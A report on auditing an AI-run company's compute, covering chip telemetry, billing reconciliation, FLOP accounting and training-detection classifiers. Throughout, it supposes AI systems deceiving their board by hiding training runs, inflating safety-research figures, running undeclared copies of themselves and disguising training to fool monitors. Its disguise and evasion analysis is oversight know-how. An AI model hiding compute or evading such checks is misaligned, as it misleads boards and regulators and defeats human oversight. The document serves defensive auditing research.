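An AI-run company would still decide what went into the report. It can filter the inventory by date, location, machine group or its own tags before requesting a signature, and machines it never enrolled won't appear. It can also delete machines from the inventory. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer sets how long the service keeps data, with a default of 365 days. The agent can also miss chips by accident. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the agent used to send no initial inventory for a machine if the driver failed to detect one of its GPUs. After a fix, the agent reports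 only the GPUs it can detect.

For the company in the example, it would be better if the cloud provider enrolled the machines, because the AI systems under review then could not influence which ones appeared. Other programs can also retrieve all of the service's data through an API, so if the provider gave the auditor access to it, the auditor could collect the records without going through the company.

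### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, compares the accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip whose reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, or about 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fiber. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The chip signs its reply, so another machine near the server can't answer in its place.

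This may be enough to establish which country a chip is in, but not how much work it has done. A board could use it to confirm that chips are near the sites an organization has declared.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the service, which had been optional, so that American officials can audit the location and authenticity of their chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as applying to some of these providers, and adds that Nvidia will visit customers' sites to check that delivered chips are still there. Nvidia said the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than two sites the size of the one in the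 power example would hold.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require safeguards against smuggling on exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose a "chip security mechanism", such as a location check by signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

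Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner might move chips before the inspectors arrived. The same objection applies to any rack count that a board arranges with advance notice.

The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

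Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed in early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defense package. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final text was not public. Even if the bill becomes law, it will cover only chips that leave the United States or move abroad, and the information will go to the government, so a board would have to obtain it separately.

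### The keepers compared

The table separates the records vendors create through sales and repairs from the readings customers choose to send them.

| Keeper | What it knows | How finely | What its records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center operator | Power, racks, network lines and visits | By tenant, often by circuit or rack | The software, and which of a cloud provider's customers used a machine |
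| Electricity supplier | Power the site takes from the grid | One total for the site; 1% of a 100-megawatt computing load equals about 700 H100s | Power generated on site, and the split between tenants, cooling and computers |
| Chip vendor, from sales and repairs | Serial numbers, first buyers and returned chips | By chip, on the date of sale or repair | Resales, current location and use |
| Chip vendor, from Fleet Intelligence | Power, utilization, configuration and approximate location | By chip, in near real time | Chips nobody enrolled, deleted machines and the purpose of the work |

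## Comparing a compute report with the provider's records

Of these outside records, the provider's count of chip-hours is the one to compare with an organization's report. The auditor reconciles the two, which means comparing separately kept records of the same activity and explaining every difference.

Suppose the company in the example moves to a larger cluster and rents 20,000 H100s from its one provider for the 30 days of November. The provider bills it for 14.4 million chip-hours. The company's monthly report accounts for 12.9 million.

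### The procedure

1. Obtain the provider's record directly. The auditor asks the provider, not the company, for the final count of chip-hours on every account the company has, broken down by hour.
2. Match the accounts and the period. If the report follows Tokyo time and the bill follows Coordinated Universal Time, the report closes the month nine hours before the bill does, and 20,000 chips run up 180,000 chip-hours in that time. A cluster that runs unchanged gains the same number of hours at the start of the month, so the totals still agree. A cluster that is growing does not.
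3. Convert both sides to one unit. A report may count machines, tokens, dollars or FLOP. Chip-hours are the safest choice because the provider measures them, whereas a figure in FLOP depends on an estimate of utilization. Different chips need separate lines, since an H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100.
4. Subtract the report from the bill. The difference is the residual, the computing in the provider's records that the report does not explain. Here it is 1.5 million chip-hours.
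5. Explain the difference. The company proposes causes, such as crashed jobs or idle machines, and the auditor tests each one against a record that the company doesn't control.
6. Investigate what is left, starting with what kind of job the chips were running.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar audit for American export controls. If the government ever limits how much computing foreign cloud providers can sell to each customer, the audit would let it check those sales. The provider gathers its allocation logs and bills, estimates each customer's total operations, adds up the customer's jobs, and checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year, it reports the totals to the government or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive.

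In their version, the provider performs every step, and both sides of the cross-check are its own records. The check could expose a job the provider forgot to count, but not a false report by the customer, because the customer's report isn't part of the comparison. A board would have to add that report and have someone other than the provider or the company do the subtraction.

### Honest reasons for a residual

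A residual of 1.5 million chip-hours is about 10% of the billed total, and careful people can leave gaps of that size without hiding anything. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a biology paper, reports its computing in unusual detail. The team's experiment-tracking service listed 309 training attempts, which took 17,506 accelerator-hours. Of these hours, 1,283 went to runs that crashed, 445 to runs that failed, and 656 to runs still in progress when the team took its count. A report that listed only the runs that finished cleanly would have left out nearly 14% of the hours.

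The tracker marks a run as finished when its logging program shuts down properly, whether or not the training reached its goal, so the biologists had to check their cluster's job scheduler to find runs that had stopped early. The scheduler also showed 839 prediction jobs that had used a further 5,585 accelerator-hours, almost a quarter of the project's combined total. The biologists describe that total as a minimum.

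The company in the example might therefore say that crashed jobs account for its missing hours. This could well be true, but it would not show what the chips computed before the crashes. A job performs calculations until it crashes, and training runs usually save copies of the model along the way. The auditor should ask when each job crashed and look for a matching drop in power or network traffic in the provider's telemetry. The same test works for machines that the company says were idle.

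The timing of the missing hours also helps explain them. A residual of 1.5 million chip-hours could mean that about 2,080 chips did undeclared work all month, or that the whole cluster did so for 75 hours. Crashes would more likely leave many small gaps on different days. The monthly totals are the same in all these cases, so the auditor needs hourly figures from both the company and the provider.

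### From chip-hours to operations

To judge how much someone could have done with the missing hours, the auditor converts them into operations:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

The provider knows how many chips were used and for how long, and the vendor publishes their peak speed, but utilization is difficult to determine. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting and distinguish two ways to do it.

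The billing data, the published peak speed and an assumed utilization give a theoretical estimate of how much computation the rented hardware could have done. Heim and colleagues call this a compute budget, which the customer can use for one large training run, several small ones, or running finished models. They treat it as an upper limit because the customer may leave chips idle or divide the budget among many jobs. But it is strictly a limit only if the assumed utilization is 100%, which gives 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP for November. Assuming 40% gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which a well-tuned job could exceed.

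An empirical estimate is based on measurements of what the hardware actually did. Heim and colleagues list several sources:

- Counters on the chip record how many instructions it has executed, though reading them may require the vendor's software.
- The flow of data to and from the chip's memory gives a less direct indication. If a job performs 200 operations for each byte it loads, and the chip loads a trillion bytes a second, the chip is performing about 200 trillion operations a second. The auditor has to know the ratio for that job.
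- Power readings also rise with activity, but not in proportion to it, and Kimpson and colleagues' tests on the A100 showed how much hidden work a plausible reading can leave room for.

Empirical estimates are more accurate, but they too can give only an upper limit for any particular job. A counter may show how many operations a chip performed, but not whether all of them belonged to the job the company declared.

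The peak speed can cause errors as well. Heim and colleagues illustrate the old American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations by saying that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the H100's published peak for 16-bit numbers, the formula gives a larger result:

60,000 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At that rate, 60,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 57 days, and 38,000 could reach it in 90. Heim and colleagues don't give the peak speed behind their figure, but it would have to be about 630 trillion operations a second. The difference doesn't affect their argument, but it would matter to a regulator who used 60,000 chips as the cutoff for closer inspection, because a customer with 45,000 could cross the threshold without attracting attention. An auditor should write down the peak speed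 and number format used.

### The November example in full

The table applies the formula to the company's bill, its report and the residual, using 989 trillion operations a second.

| | Chip-hours | FLOP at 30% utilization | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 50% | FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's bill | 14.4 million | 1.54 × 10^25 | 2.05 × 10^25 | 2.56 × 10^25 | 5.13 × 10^25 |
| Company's report | 12.9 million | 1.38 × 10^25 | 1.84 × 10^25 | 2.30 × 10^25 | 4.59 × 10^25 |
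| Residual | 1.5 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 |

At 40% utilization, the missing hours allow about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 30 billion weights on about 12 trillion tokens, using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token. Even at peak speed, the missing hours from this one month would not be enough for a training run at the threshold.

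### Work hidden inside the declared hours

The 12.9 million chip-hours that the company did declare are the larger weakness. Suppose the company reports that its jobs ran at 40% utilization, and the auditor has no way to tell 40% from 50%. If the jobs really ran at 50%, they needed only 10.3 million chip-hours. The company could have used the other 2.6 million for something else, and the bill would look exactly the same. The hidden work would come to:

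12.9 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.10 ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than twice what the missing hours allow. An uncertainty of 4.7 percentage points would be enough to match them. So a company that wanted to conceal a training run would do better to overstate how long its declared jobs took than to leave hours out of its report.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a version of compute accounting that covers both problems. A data-center operator adds up the computing that it has declared and that inspectors have verified, then compares the total with the most its chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a prohibited training run, the operator has shown that it didn't carry one out. The report rates the method's feasibility as medium and says it is achievable in under a year.

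The usefulness of this test depends on how much computation the inspectors assume the chips could have done. Subtracting the company's declared jobs, 1.84 × 10^25 FLOP, from the peak figure for all the billed chip time leaves 3.3 × 10^25. That is more than three times the European threshold, so the test would be inconclusive. If the inspectors could be sure that no job on this cluster ran above 50% utilization, the remainder would be 7.3 × 10^24 and the company would pass, but with a ceiling of about 55% it would no longer pass. Because a few percentage points of utilization can change the result, a board should not accept the company's own estimate.

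An auditor can narrow the range of possible compute for a declared training run by asking for the size of the model and the amount of training text. Suppose all 12.9 million chip-hours went into training a model of 200 billion weights on 15.3 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token gives 1.84 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of what the chips could have done at peak. The auditor can count the weights in the finished model and have someone outside the company time a short stretch of the same job on similar machines. If the job reaches 50% of peak on those machines, the company has to explain why it needed so many hours. Inference is harder to check because its utilization rises and falls with demand.

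Chips may also do more arithmetic than the rule of thumb predicts. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 is ordinary recomputation, but it could look like undeclared work on the chips' counters. A company could also attribute operations from an undeclared job to recomputation. Re-running part of the declared job would show how much it recomputes, provided the company hands over the code and data.

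### Claims about how computing was divided

An organization may also report computing it never did, especially for work that earns it trust. If the company reported 15 million chip-hours in November, the subtraction would give a negative residual, and the auditor would look for double counting or machines from another source. But if the company exaggerated only the share that went to safety research, the total would still be correct and the subtraction would not detect the exaggeration.

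OpenAI made a well-known promise of this kind in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more GPUs. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then and didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

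In a letter published that summer by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices, including what percentage of its computing went to safety research if it wasn't honoring the pledge. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge "over multiple years". Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the pledge in a post quoted by NDTV as a commitment of at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

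Kahn's sources are anonymous, but they agree on the main point, and their account is good evidence that the team was short of computing. It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The original announcement said many teams would contribute, and the four years don't end until July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

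The choice of total matters just as much. Suppose a company had secured 100 million chip-hours when it made such a pledge. It would have committed 20 million to safety research over four years, an average of 5 million a year. If it used 500 million chip-hours in the fourth year, 5 million would be 1% of that year's computing. Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the company's computing would expect 100 million that year. A provider could confirm the totals, but not which chip-hours counted as safety research.

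More recent claims are better defined. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computing as one of three measures that the company shares with the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development computing between July 13 and 20. This specifies both the period and the total used to calculate the percentage. However, it is the company's own estimate for a single week, and the figure would be lower as a share of all the company's computing. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to its data, and monitor measures like this one. Unlike a cloud provider, they could see what the jobs were.

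### A separate account for each purpose

In the November example, suppose the company reports that it used 2.9 million chip-hours, a fifth of its bill, for safety research, when it actually used 0.9 million for that and the other 2 million to train a successor model. The report still adds up to 12.9 million, and the residual is still 1.5 million.

False claims can also cancel each other out. If the company left a secret run of 1.5 million chip-hours out of its report and overstated its safety research by the same amount, the report's total would still match the bill. The company receives the invoice too, so an AI system trying to deceive the board could always produce a matching total. Matching totals are therefore good evidence against an honest mistake, such as a forgotten cluster, but weak evidence against deliberate concealment. To find a false entry, the auditor has to compare the records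 in more detail than the monthly total.

A company could use a separate account with the provider for each purpose, such as customer service, training and safety research. The provider already meters accounts separately. If the company then reported 2.9 million chip-hours of safety research and the provider had billed that account for 0.9 million, the claim would be wrong unless the company could show that it did the rest of the work under other accounts. The rule has to be in place before the work begins. Otherwise the company can say that the missing research happened elsewhere, much as OpenAI answered criticism about one team by pointing to efforts across the whole company.

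Separate accounts would make it harder for the company to write a false claim after the fact, because it would have to choose the account for each job when it ran the job and couldn't relabel a month's jobs when it drafted the report. As with the activity logs, this works only if humans hold the management account.

The provider would still know only which account the machines were assigned to. The company could train its successor model in the safety account, or assign 4,000 chips to that account and leave them idle all month. In the second case, the provider would bill 2.88 million chip-hours, exactly 20% of the total, even though no research was done. Telemetry would expose the idle chips, but it wouldn't distinguish safety research from other training that uses the chips in the same way. Some jobs also serve several purposes. If safety researchers study a model that the company trained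 to sell, the board has to decide in advance whether any of the training counts toward the safety share.

People who do the work the compute was meant for can supply some of the missing evidence. The Superalignment researchers knew that OpenAI had refused their requests for compute. If their work had had a separate account, they could also have cited a figure from the provider. But in an AI-run organization the researchers may be AI agents, so a board would want at least some humans who can see the account and its jobs.

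Future chips might link computing to a particular model without such witnesses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. The owner could then prove that training a certain model took less than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number or other technical details. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain before such chips would be secure enough. Humans would still have to judge whether the model was part of safety research.

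## Telling training from other uses of the same chips

In the November example, subtracting the company's report from the provider's bill leaves 1.5 million chip-hours unexplained. Suppose the company attributes them to customer use that its own counter missed, when it was in fact secretly training a successor. The provider would bill the same hours either way, but training and inference differ in their power draw, memory use and network traffic. Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from such signals. According to Heim and colleagues, providers often already use these readings to understand their customers' jobs and improve their services.

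### Why training and inference leave different traces

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work backward to find how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, which is why the rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for inference.

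When many chips train one model, they have to exchange results at every step. Their power draw is high while they calculate and drops by about 30% while they exchange data, according to published measurements used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. This cycle repeats about once a second on all the chips at the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites swings of tens of megawatts in a data center's power use during the training of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights.

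Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the weight update is the easiest part of training to recognize on a single chip. Power draw dips briefly during the update, which they say is probably because the chip's memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic does.

Inference has a different pattern. The chip reads the user's whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time (decode) and spends much of that time fetching data from memory. *AIMeter* (2025) describes a test of a small Llama model in which peak power was nearly 90 watts higher during prefill than during decode. Chips serving users switch rapidly between prefill, decode and idling, according to *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026). Requests arrive at irregular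 times and the server keeps regrouping them, so the chips usually don't share a steady rhythm.

Training and serving users differ even more in their network traffic. If several groups of chips train copies of a model on different data, each group must share corrections about as large as the model at every step. For 200 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes per step. A group that serves users exchanges only tokens with the outside, and a page of text takes a few kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, while large training runs link thousands.

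Other signals are less useful. Training constantly changes the weights in memory, while inference does not, but it is unclear how an outsider could monitor this reliably. Utilization tends to be steadier in training, though a developer can make a training job less efficient. The number format is a poor clue, because some developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

### Classifiers and signature checks

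An auditor could use these traces to build a classifier. Someone runs many examples of training, inference and other work, labels each recording, and uses a program to find the patterns that distinguish them. The auditor then applies the program to recordings from the organization's chips, and it flags jobs that resemble training.

In a signature check, the auditor instead records readings only from the work the organization has declared, and the program flags any later reading that doesn't fit. An alarm means that the chips did something the organization hadn't declared. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes this method for international inspections. Inspectors would see the operator's code while recording the permitted jobs, to confirm that the jobs were what the operator said. They wouldn't need the code again unless the readings or the jobs changed significantly.

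A classifier needs examples of whatever the auditor is looking for, preferably including disguised versions, and it has to work on chips that the examples didn't come from. The signature check avoids both problems, but it works only if the declaration is complete and the recording is honest. Heim and colleagues suggest a combination for cloud providers, in which customers declare what they will run, the provider's classifier tests the declaration, and staff follow up on uncertain cases.

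### Experiments on real chips

By 2022, researchers could identify jobs from chip readings when nobody was trying to hide them. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes more than 17,000 labelled series of GPU readings from ten neural-network models running on a cluster at MIT. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on this data told the ten models apart with 95% accuracy. The classifiers were trained to recognize the model, not to distinguish training from inference. The researchers who collected the data also ran the labelled jobs themselves, using more uniform software than a provider's customers would.

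In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine types of Nvidia GPU, using up to eight GPUs at once. Every second, they recorded nine standard readings from each chip, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier, a random forest of 400 decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, even though almost half of the 867 training runs were disguised. Five seconds of readings worked nearly as well as thirty. Accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99% when the classifier learned from eight of the GPU types and was tested on the one left out.

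A cloud provider can take these readings from its own system, which runs beneath the customer's programs. An organization that owns its hardware could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to it only if the chips have protections against that.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three forms of training. Their classifier first separated AI from other computing, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. Keeping only one sample in 256 made little difference, so a much slower meter might be enough. However,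 someone would have to install and guard the probe.

An independent test suggests that the 97% may not carry over to other people's recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. One labelled every sample of ordinary prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of them but entirely missed one of the runs that hid training beside inference. Kimpson's model was much smaller and the measuring equipment was set up differently, which may explain the errors. But an auditor with a ready-made classifier would face the same kind of mismatch and wouldn't know in advance which error to expect.

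### Finding the rhythm in a building's power

One meter for a whole building would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined whether such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of training. They simulated the readings because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. One large job took 90% of the simulated site's peak computing power, and smaller training jobs took the rest. They tried to tell from five minutes of readings whether the large job was training or inference.

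The rhythm of a real run drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, which makes a simple search for one fixed frequency less reliable. In the simulation, such a search found 98% of the training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 59% after a slight drift. The researchers then used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the inference cases.

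The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. An ordinary billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would therefore be useless for this purpose, even if its totals were accurate.

Training isn't the only work with the kind of regular cycle that the method detects. A company that processes a large batch of documents overnight might run inference in a similar rhythm. A declared update of an existing model would also set off the alarm, because it is training. The simulation is weakest on inference, because the published model that the researchers used for training power didn't cover it. They built their own model of inference power and hadn't checked it against real measurements.

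### Checking chips against declared work

Kimpson's 2026 experiment appears to be the first test of a signature check using measurements from outside the chip. It used one H200 and a language model with 168 million weights, and produced 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The program received no examples of training. It learned the pattern of the declared work from recordings made over several days, and separate recordings of decode and idling set its alarm threshold.

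With this reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference. The check detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median delay from the first training step to detection was 3.0 seconds.

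The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. It raised none during declared inference, which lasted less than half an hour, and that result is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour. On the program's scale of unfamiliarity, declared samples scored between 0.39 and 0.68, slightly overlapping the range of 0.66 to 0.71 for hidden training and non-AI work.

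When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged every prefill sample, and a real auditor would quickly notice that something was wrong. When the reference came from only a few minutes of a single session, the check wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it can make the check fail silently. An organization that interfered with the recording could lead the program to accept training as normal, and honest mistakes in assembling the reference can have a similar effect. In one of Kimpson's tests, a faulty reference caused the check to miss all 188 bursts and raise no alarms on declared work, so a board looking at the results would have found nothing wrong.

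The auditor therefore has to witness the recording and make sure that only the declared jobs are running. In an AI-run organization, the witness shouldn't be one of the organization's own agents. The auditor should also run known training from time to time and confirm that the check detects it. This test can mislead, because a damaged check may still catch ordinary training while missing training that more closely resembles the declared work.

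### Deliberate disguise

All four 2026 studies tested jobs disguised as something else. The table shows how often the programs still detected them. The two classifiers had no examples of the disguise they were tested on.

| Experiment | Disguises tested | Detection of most disguises | Detection of the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 20 families | 95.2% on average, leaving out attackers who had studied the classifier | 43–87%, by attackers who had studied it |
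| Gargiulo and Kulp, supply current | 4 | At least 99% for three of them | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test for the weight update |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulation | 8, plus a stronger variant of one | At least 95% of five-minute samples in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute samples, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Kimpson, signature check | 5 | At least 99.9% of five-second samples | No lower |

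Kimpson's result looks the strongest, but it was tested against easier disguises. Kimpson didn't adapt them to the signature check and left out the one that had caused the most trouble for both classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari went further by giving the attacker the classifier's internal details. An AI system with time to experiment could be more like that attacker than a careless customer, so the lower figures are a better guide to an AI-run organization.

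Monitoring for longer makes disguised training easier to detect. In the simulation, the disguise that was hardest to detect went unnoticed in most five-minute samples, but an auditor who combined a full day of samples would catch 87% of runs while falsely flagging about one honest site in a thousand.

Disguising training also takes extra computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's four versions slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a test on a model with 30 million weights, the hardest disguise in the simulation required 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that figure held for large models, the 1.5 million missing chip-hours would achieve only as much training as about 780,000 undisguised chip-hours. For the same amount of training, a company that disguised its work would therefore have to explain a larger gap between its report and the bill, or exaggerate its declared work more.

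### False alarms, larger clusters and new kinds of work

Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 jobs that customers have declared as inference, and 10 of them are secretly training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified 98.9% of training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If the same rates applied to whole jobs, it would flag all 10 training jobs and about 30 inference jobs, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider has to report its suspicions to a regulator.

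A false alarm does a board less harm, because it leads to questions inside the board's own organization. But there could still be too many alarms to handle. At Kimpson's rate of one alarm every 8.8 hours, separate probes on 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 alarms an hour. The auditor could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips in step. This would remove random errors but not systematic ones. If a classifier mistakes every prefill for training, as one did in Kimpson's test, monitoring more chips for longer would not correct the error.

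No one has published such a test on a real cluster of thousands of chips. A larger scale might make detection easier, because the chips have to communicate and their power use rises and falls together. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several GPUs, a higher rate than for most single-GPU disguises. But results from eight GPUs may not hold for 20,000, and the simulation of a whole building can't confirm how its power delivery, cooling and mix of jobs would affect the signal.

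The signature check is also harder to apply to work that keeps changing. Kimpson's list contained three activities of one model, and the experiment didn't measure how the effort grows with a longer list. A company whose agents write new programs and try new models every day would keep creating jobs that weren't on the list. The auditor would have to record each job before it ran, or the check would keep raising alarms. It would be more practical to apply the check to machines that the company reserves for a few stable jobs, such as answering customers, and have humans review the experimental work on other machines.

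An alarm from the signature check doesn't establish that anyone trained a model, either. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that performed every training step but discarded the changes to the weights. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

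### The kind of job and its purpose

Suppose the company reports 10 million chip-hours of inference for customers in November, and an error-free classifier confirms that its chips ran inference for 10 million chip-hours. But customers used only 8 million. The company's AI systems used the other 2 million to run copies of themselves on a project the board doesn't know about. The chips were reading prompts and writing tokens in both cases, perhaps with the same model on the same machines. The report would be false even though the classifier was right. A signature check wouldn't detect the problem either, because inference was on the list of declared work.

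The hidden project could be large. At 10% utilization, since inference often runs further below the peak than training:

2 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.10 ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP

For a model with 200 billion weights, this is enough to process about 1.8 trillion tokens. An agent that continuously reads and writes 100 tokens a second processes about 260 million in a month, so the project could run nearly 6,900 such agents for a month.

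The provider's readings might show some differences between customer use and internal agents. Customers tend to be less active at night, and the answers they receive leave the data center, while internal agents may work around the clock and exchange most of their text with nearby machines. But none of these experiments tested whether an auditor could use such patterns. The patterns could also come from customers in other time zones or customers who run their own agents. An outside firm's agent working on software would look much like one of the company's agents doing the same work.

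The same limit applies to training, as the example of the safety account showed. The size of a run may suggest whether the company was updating an existing model or building a successor, but it doesn't prove which. Some jobs also mix training and inference. In reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, a model runs inference to make many attempts at a task, and the developer then adjusts its weights according to the results.

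Power and memory readings also do not identify who ordered a job, and the provider's activity log may show only whose credentials were used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the similar question of whether a provider's data could show that an inference job involved malicious cyber activity.

Learning more about the purpose requires examining the text itself. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes a trusted program inside the data center that would read a model's inputs and outputs and report to inspectors only whether they were permitted. The paper estimates that the program would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10% to the cost of inference. The program would need access to all the text and a clear rule to apply. A ban on any discussion of cybersecurity is easier to apply than a ban on helping with cyberattacks. A board's rule might be even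 harder to apply, because a request to improve some training code could come from a paying customer or from the company's own undeclared project.

Customers could supply some evidence without revealing any text. They have their own bills, so an auditor could ask the largest customers how many tokens they bought and compare the total with the inference the company says it did for them. In the example, customers would account for about 7.1 trillion tokens, while the chips could have processed 8.9 trillion at 10% utilization. But at 8% utilization, the customers' tokens alone would have taken all 10 million chip-hours. The auditor would have to time the model on similar machines, with a similar mix of requests, before treating the gap as evidence of other work.

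## What outside records revealed or missed in actual incidents

There seems to be no published case in which an auditor checked an AI organization's compute report against a provider's bill and caught a false figure. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which an intruder or an AI agent used computers in ways their owners hadn't approved. Some records were usage totals, which measure how much computing or telephone time an account used. Others were security logs, which list individual events such as logins, file requests and blocked connections.

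### Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 1986

In August 1986, the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California couldn't balance its accounts of the time people spent on its shared computers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* put the error at 75 cents. According to the podcast Malicious Life, an hour on one of the machines cost hundreds of dollars. At $300 an hour, for example, 75 cents would pay for nine seconds.

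Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who worked on the laboratory's computers, investigated. He explains in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) that the accounting program couldn't balance its books because someone had added an account without a billing address. Soon afterward, the National Computer Security Center reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's machines. Staff removed the account, but then detected someone with a system manager's privileges trying to change the accounting records.

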